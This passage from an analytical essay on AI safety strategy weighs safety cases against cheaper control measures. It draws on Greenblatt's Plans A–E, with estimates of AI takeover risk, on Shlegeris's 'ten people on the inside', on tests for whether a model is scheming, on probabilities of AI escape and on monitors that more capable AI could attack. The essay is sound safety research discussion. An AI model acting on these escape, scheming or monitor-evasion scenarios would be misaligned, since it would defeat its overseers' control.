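The decision resembles a safety case in one respect, because Anthropic held back a model that did not yet meet a safety standard. But the company set the standard itself, and other research continued. Lifland says the AI Futures Project's model estimates the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Greenblatt had predicted short delays for safety, so the six weeks are consistent with his argument. They do count against any stronger claim that a leading company would never give up time in the race unless forced.

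Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that if it did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI roughly at the level of TEDAI by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about four months. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the risk.

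*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, whereas a safety-case rule would require it to stop even if it were only uncertain. RogerDearnaley reports that Amodei has put the chance of disaster at around 15–25%. If that is right, his estimate is 60 to 100 times the limit in Greenblatt's example, but well below the 50% at which Greenblatt expected some companies to stop.

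### Outside auditors and the White House

The American government had also become more involved. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December they agreed that by the end of the year they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

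None of these milestones requires a company to get an auditor's approval before training or releasing a model. So far, the accord fits Greenblatt's expectation that the government would do something, but not enough to make companies wait for a safety case. The accord is closer to his proposal for outside review. Anthropic has gone further by bringing in evaluators with access similar to employees', much as he recommended.

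This could change if the commitments became law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Amodei has also called for giving the government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, including models meant only for internal use. A company without a convincing safety case might then have to stop.

Alek Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks auditors with such a veto would probably let dangerous models through. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while under great pressure to let progress continue, and their approval would make a reckless company look responsible.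 Westover would rather limit AI research immediately, for example by barring companies from using models less than six months old for that research. Regulators could enforce that rule without deciding whether any particular model was safe.

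## Which research the argument favours

If companies will build TEDAI without a high-assurance safety case, research has to help developers who proceed without one. Greenblatt therefore advises researchers on which tests are worth building and which kind of company to plan for.

### Whether a result would change anyone's actions

Greenblatt thinks research that measures risk is much more valuable if it could produce legible evidence of danger, meaning evidence that outsiders can understand and check, or show developers which safety technique works better. He worries that some researchers are instead building tests that would support a safety case if the results were good, but whose bad results wouldn't change what anyone did.

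A footnote explains how a test can be lopsided in this way. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and they devise a strict test that they think the model has a 10% chance of passing. A pass would lower their estimate of scheming to 2%. But the average of the two possible estimates after the test, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the original 20%, so a failure would raise the estimate only to 22%. The test would help a company that needed a safety case, but the model would probably fail, and the company would then learn almost nothing.

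Now suppose the model has a 90% chance of passing a different test, and a pass would lower the estimate only to 15%. A failure would then raise it to 65%. This test would add little to a safety case, but a failure would lead researchers to think the model was probably scheming, which might change a company's plans.

He allows for exceptions. Someone more optimistic about regulation would value safety-case tests more, and a risk assessment too complicated to persuade outsiders might still help some companies make better decisions. Whether a company acts on a bad result also depends on how burdensome the response would be. A company that would never pause for years over a result might still install a filter, much as Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological weapons in 2025.

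### How much caution to plan for

Greenblatt's advice uses categories from his Redwood colleague Buck Shlegeris, who sorts developers by how much care they are able and willing to take. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a "safety case" regime in which developers are so cautious that overall risk would be minimal if all of them behaved this way. Shlegeris usually takes this level of caution to mean less than a 1% chance that a developer's AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model tries pretty hard to get past the safeguards. If only models that try can escape, a developer that meets the 5% limit also meets the 1% limit as long as the chance that the model tries is at most 20%.

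Greenblatt thinks people preparing for short timelines should concentrate on two regimes, the "rushed reasonable developer" and the "rushed unreasonable developer". A rushed reasonable developer takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to implement safeguards carefully. A rushed unreasonable developer is bad at safety measures and doesn't want to put much effort into them.

Shlegeris has suggested reasons why researchers plan too much for cautious developers. If company staff accurately described how little delay their employer would tolerate, they would seem to be calling it reckless. Outside the companies, people who worry about safety are reluctant to publicly discuss measures that demand little of companies, because this might make it more acceptable for companies to do no more. They also hope that a large demand will make a smaller one look reasonable. These incentives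 could explain why researchers are too optimistic, but they aren't evidence of how cautious companies will be. The outsiders' tactic might also work, in which case planning openly for careless companies would make it less effective.

### Ten people with a small budget

*Ten people on the inside* examines one version of the unreasonable regime, in which a company talks about AI risk in general but does not take misalignment very seriously. Only ten of its employees are really worried about misalignment. They have some freedom to start projects but little influence, and they can carry on as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them.

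Their safety measures therefore have to use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also have to be easy for everyone else to follow, because the company will reverse anything that makes other people's work harder. The team can still use a complicated technique if nobody else has to deal with the complexity. He thinks many control techniques are like this, which has made him more enthusiastic about control research.

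The ten have the same three tasks a responsible developer would have. They can gather concrete evidence of risk to build political will, add safeguards that make escape and other disasters less likely, and do alignment research aimed at a model that people could trust as much as possible with important decisions.

Many more people who worry about catastrophe will work outside the company than inside it, so Shlegeris wants research that the ten people inside can import. If the careless company leads the field, responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritise research it can use over making their own AI safer. If several companies are equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave research for the common good to others.

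Most objections in the comments are about whether the ten could do even this much. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought virtually every useful measure would make someone's work harder. He later made a partial exception for monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact, which he expected to cause only manageable trouble. Another commenter agreed with his general point, saying that in a company where things only just work, people will resist any change unless its benefit justifies the risk of breaking something.

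Shah also disputed the 3% computing budget. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to use that figure started from 1%, because ten people are 1% of 1,000 researchers. The commenter then raised it because some safety work, such as monitoring internal use, is easy to justify on other grounds and could attract more computing power. Shah also started from 1% but lowered it to about 0.3%, because the ten-person team doesn't need a lot of computing power and its work is less useful to the company than other people's. He didn't think the difference was decisive, because the team could still do useful work with 0.3%.

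The ten might also be unable to get information from other teams, or the company might stop hiring people like them. A small trusted group might use AI to build superintelligence without telling the rest of the staff. An irresponsible company might stop the ten from publishing evidence of danger, which would make the first of their three tasks much harder.

These objections make the ten look weaker, but they don't strengthen the argument for safety cases. A company that won't accept a slightly slower workflow is even less likely to wait for a safety case. The objections do suggest that "cheap" should take into account colleagues' time and goodwill, which research papers rarely measure.

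### Risk under Plans A to E

Later in 2025, Greenblatt set out plans for these different levels of political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which also includes a Plan E for a company where almost nobody is working on the problem. In several of the plans, people eventually hand over to AI, letting AI systems run safety research, build their own successors and make strategic decisions.

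| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work is possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years of heavy investment during slow, controlled progress |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead of one to three years | A focused effort during the lead |
| C | The leading company, which has a lead of two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly shaky handover |
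| D | A small team inside the company | Getting research out of AI with limited computing power, and preparing a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Building political will comes first |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D.

He revised some of these figures for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario he wrote with five others. It recommends a Plan A in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Greenblatt put the risk under Plan A at about 19% and left the risk under Plan D at about 45%. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that he put the risk under Plan C at about 20% and gave Plan D a 28% chance of happening. All five authors who gave odds considered Plan D the most likely.

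If these figures are comparable, Greenblatt's estimates put nearly all the benefit of greater political will in the move from Plan D to Plan C. A responsible company that leads by a few months and uses that time for safety work would, on his estimates, reduce the risk almost as much as an international agreement. His co-authors Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree. Hamamoto reports that they put the risk under Plan C at roughly 70%, while none of the authors puts it above 30% under Plan A. On Larsen and Kokotajlo's view, preparing for Plan C is a much worse substitute for working towards an agreement than it is on Greenblatt's.

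The scenario also makes Shah's objection more serious, because it counts a company as following Plan D only if it devotes at least 1% of its resources to safety, and calls anything less Plan E. A team with 3% of the computing power would meet that threshold, but a team with 0.3% would not unless the company devoted more resources to safety elsewhere. On Greenblatt's 2025 figures, risk is about 30 percentage points higher under Plan E than under Plan D.

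The best reason to focus on scenarios with low political will may be that little safety work would otherwise be done for them. Eli Lifland estimated that a company following Plan D would get about 200 researcher-years of safety work, compared with a million under Plan A. One extra researcher-year would add 0.5% to the first total and 0.0001% to the second. If the world agrees to slow down, much of the research can also be done after the agreement.

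### From cheap measures to larger sacrifices

By 2026 Shlegeris was less enthusiastic about relying on the ten people. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he still considered it a plausible and important way to reduce risk for a few employees to use techniques that require little sacrifice from the company. But he had become relatively more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He worried that looking at the problem from a company's point of view had made him think too much about what people with little influence could do.

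The essay examines an assumption behind much of Redwood's earlier work, that a developer has a limited safety budget and spends it on whatever reduces risk most per dollar. On that assumption, researchers can help by inventing cheaper techniques or getting the budget increased. The assumption fits a rushed reasonable developer, and also a company whose employees can bargain for particular safeguards, perhaps by threatening to quit, because the employees will ask for the ones they think work best.

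It fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A company criticised by poorly informed staff will choose the measures that placate them most cheaply. A company facing outside auditors will work on whatever the auditors can justify to their own audience. Increasing the safety budget may then pay for measures that look good but do little. Shlegeris would instead judge a proposal partly by how easy it is to explain, who already supports it, and whether outsiders can verify the company's compliance. He favours control partly because outsiders can check it more reliably than they can check alignment.

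Redwood Research is equally doubtful about legal limits on risk. Shlegeris expects companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year. Regulators who believed those numbers would take much more drastic action than setting a limit. If a law required companies to keep risk below some threshold, he would almost certainly be more suspicious of the risk assessment than of the threshold.

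By Greenblatt's figures, larger sacrifices might be worth pursuing. A technique that required little sacrifice and removed a tenth of the risk under Plan D would lower it by 4.5 percentage points, while moving a company from Plan D to Plan C would lower it by 25 points. A campaign with an 18% chance of achieving that move would reduce expected risk as much as the technique, if it did no harm when it failed. Researchers can contribute to both, since clear evidence of danger might persuade a company to move.

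Techniques that take little effort may also become less effective over time. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that many monitors can be attacked, and worried that AI systems with better hacking skills will cancel much of the techniques' benefit.

### Research for a more cautious world

Some researchers object to choosing what to work on based on how difficult safety cases are at present. In 2024, Shlegeris argued that safety engineering was a poor model for AI because an AI might be working against its developers. A critic replied that this reflected a lack of skill, since nobody yet knew how to stop AI systems from becoming adversaries, and that learning how had traditionally been the main aim of alignment research. Shlegeris conceded that he had assumed developers must treat their AI as an adversary, and that a safety case might in theory avoid that assumption.

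The critic's point is a good reason not to abandon the underlying science. If everyone worked only on what a careless company would adopt this year, nobody would make the discoveries that could allow a strong safety case. But the point doesn't justify work on the safety case itself, such as templates and standards of proof, because that work cannot produce those discoveries.

A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* also objected that the best plan might be one that helps only in a minority of possible futures. Alignment plans differ so much in usefulness that a large enough benefit can make up for a low chance of success.

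A method that helps only where political will is high can be the better choice even if high political will is unlikely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one method cuts the risk by 20 percentage points, but only where political will is high, while another cuts it by 2 points everywhere. If *p* is the probability of high political will, the first method cuts the risk by 20 × *p* points on average, which is more than 2 when *p* is above 10%.

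*AI 2040* includes estimates from some of its authors, who put the chance of Plan A at between 3% and 15%. Those estimates fall on both sides of the 10% threshold, so a method that needed an international agreement would be worth pursuing on some of them and not on others. A method that a responsible company could adopt on its own would meet the threshold more easily. The same authors give Plan C a further 10% to 20%, not counting the plans in between.

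There also has to be enough risk left to remove. In 2025, Greenblatt estimated that only 7% risk remained under Plan A, so even an addition that removed all of it would beat the 2-point method only if Plan A were more than 29% likely. In 2026 he raised this estimate to 19%, which lowers the threshold to about 11%. His revision therefore strengthened the argument for ambitious research, even though he still considered Plan D the most likely future.

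Research can change political will, which the example treats as fixed. A company is more likely to accept a three-month delay if researchers can show that it will accomplish something. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks suggests that companies respond to safety goals they can achieve. An ambitious method might therefore be worth developing partly because it would make it easier for companies to be cautious.

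### Greenblatt's priorities in 2026

Greenblatt and Larsen set out what a company should do under Plan C in a rough roadmap published alongside the scenario. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises their thinking. They assume a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, whose leaders are willing to slow down for several months but inclined to keep going.

The company first prepares, until AI roughly triples the rate of research labour. After that, scheming becomes a serious concern, but AI can also do a lot of safety work. The company works to prevent disasters and to get the best possible safety research out of its models. By default, it pauses when the models are capable enough that, if aligned, they could take over AI research and continuing safety work. It uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, then hands this work over to them with some of the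 lead remaining so they can proceed safely too.

Pausing this late gives the company more capable AI to help with the work, but also means running dangerous systems earlier. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control at that stage in return for more time to make the handover safe. A company that required a high-assurance safety case could not make this trade.

Their technical priorities follow from this schedule. They say researchers should prevent a catastrophe before the handover, make the models more aligned, and make them better at safety work relative to their general abilities. They also say the company should use AI to buy time, for example by developing technology to verify international agreements and by demonstrating risks to governments. Greenblatt and Larsen don't claim that these measures would ensure a high degree of safety. They say that a takeover by misaligned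 AI is arguably the most likely outcome, which fits Larsen's estimate for Plan C much better than Greenblatt's.

The roadmap also includes, as a serious option, a plan that Greenblatt had mostly argued against in 2025. A responsible company in the lead could stop improving its AI, let rivals overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research for them to use. The two authors doubt that chief executives would agree to this, or that rivals would apply the research well. But they think people may look back on it as the obviously moral choice.

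### Where researchers might work

Greenblatt's argument also affects where people should work. He thought anyone who wanted to strengthen Anthropic because it would pause without a safety case should reconsider, although he considered the company worth strengthening for other reasons. Shlegeris usually advises safety-minded staff not to leave companies with few people like them. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where one more such person adds less because so many already work there.

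Clymer advises people who want to work on safety cases to join an AI company and help write them, starting with Anthropic. But he thinks they would do more good by doing ordinary alignment or control research at such a company, or by raising public awareness if they are suited to it. An anonymous expert who answered the same questions thought safety cases should probably be a large focus of AI governance.

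The author who collected these views would ideally like the law to require strong safety cases, but doubts that the AI safety community should now put more work into them. The author recommends technical research that is useful whether or not governments ever rely on safety cases. For example, a rushed company can use control evaluations to choose a cheap monitor, and a more cautious one could use the same results as evidence in a safety case.
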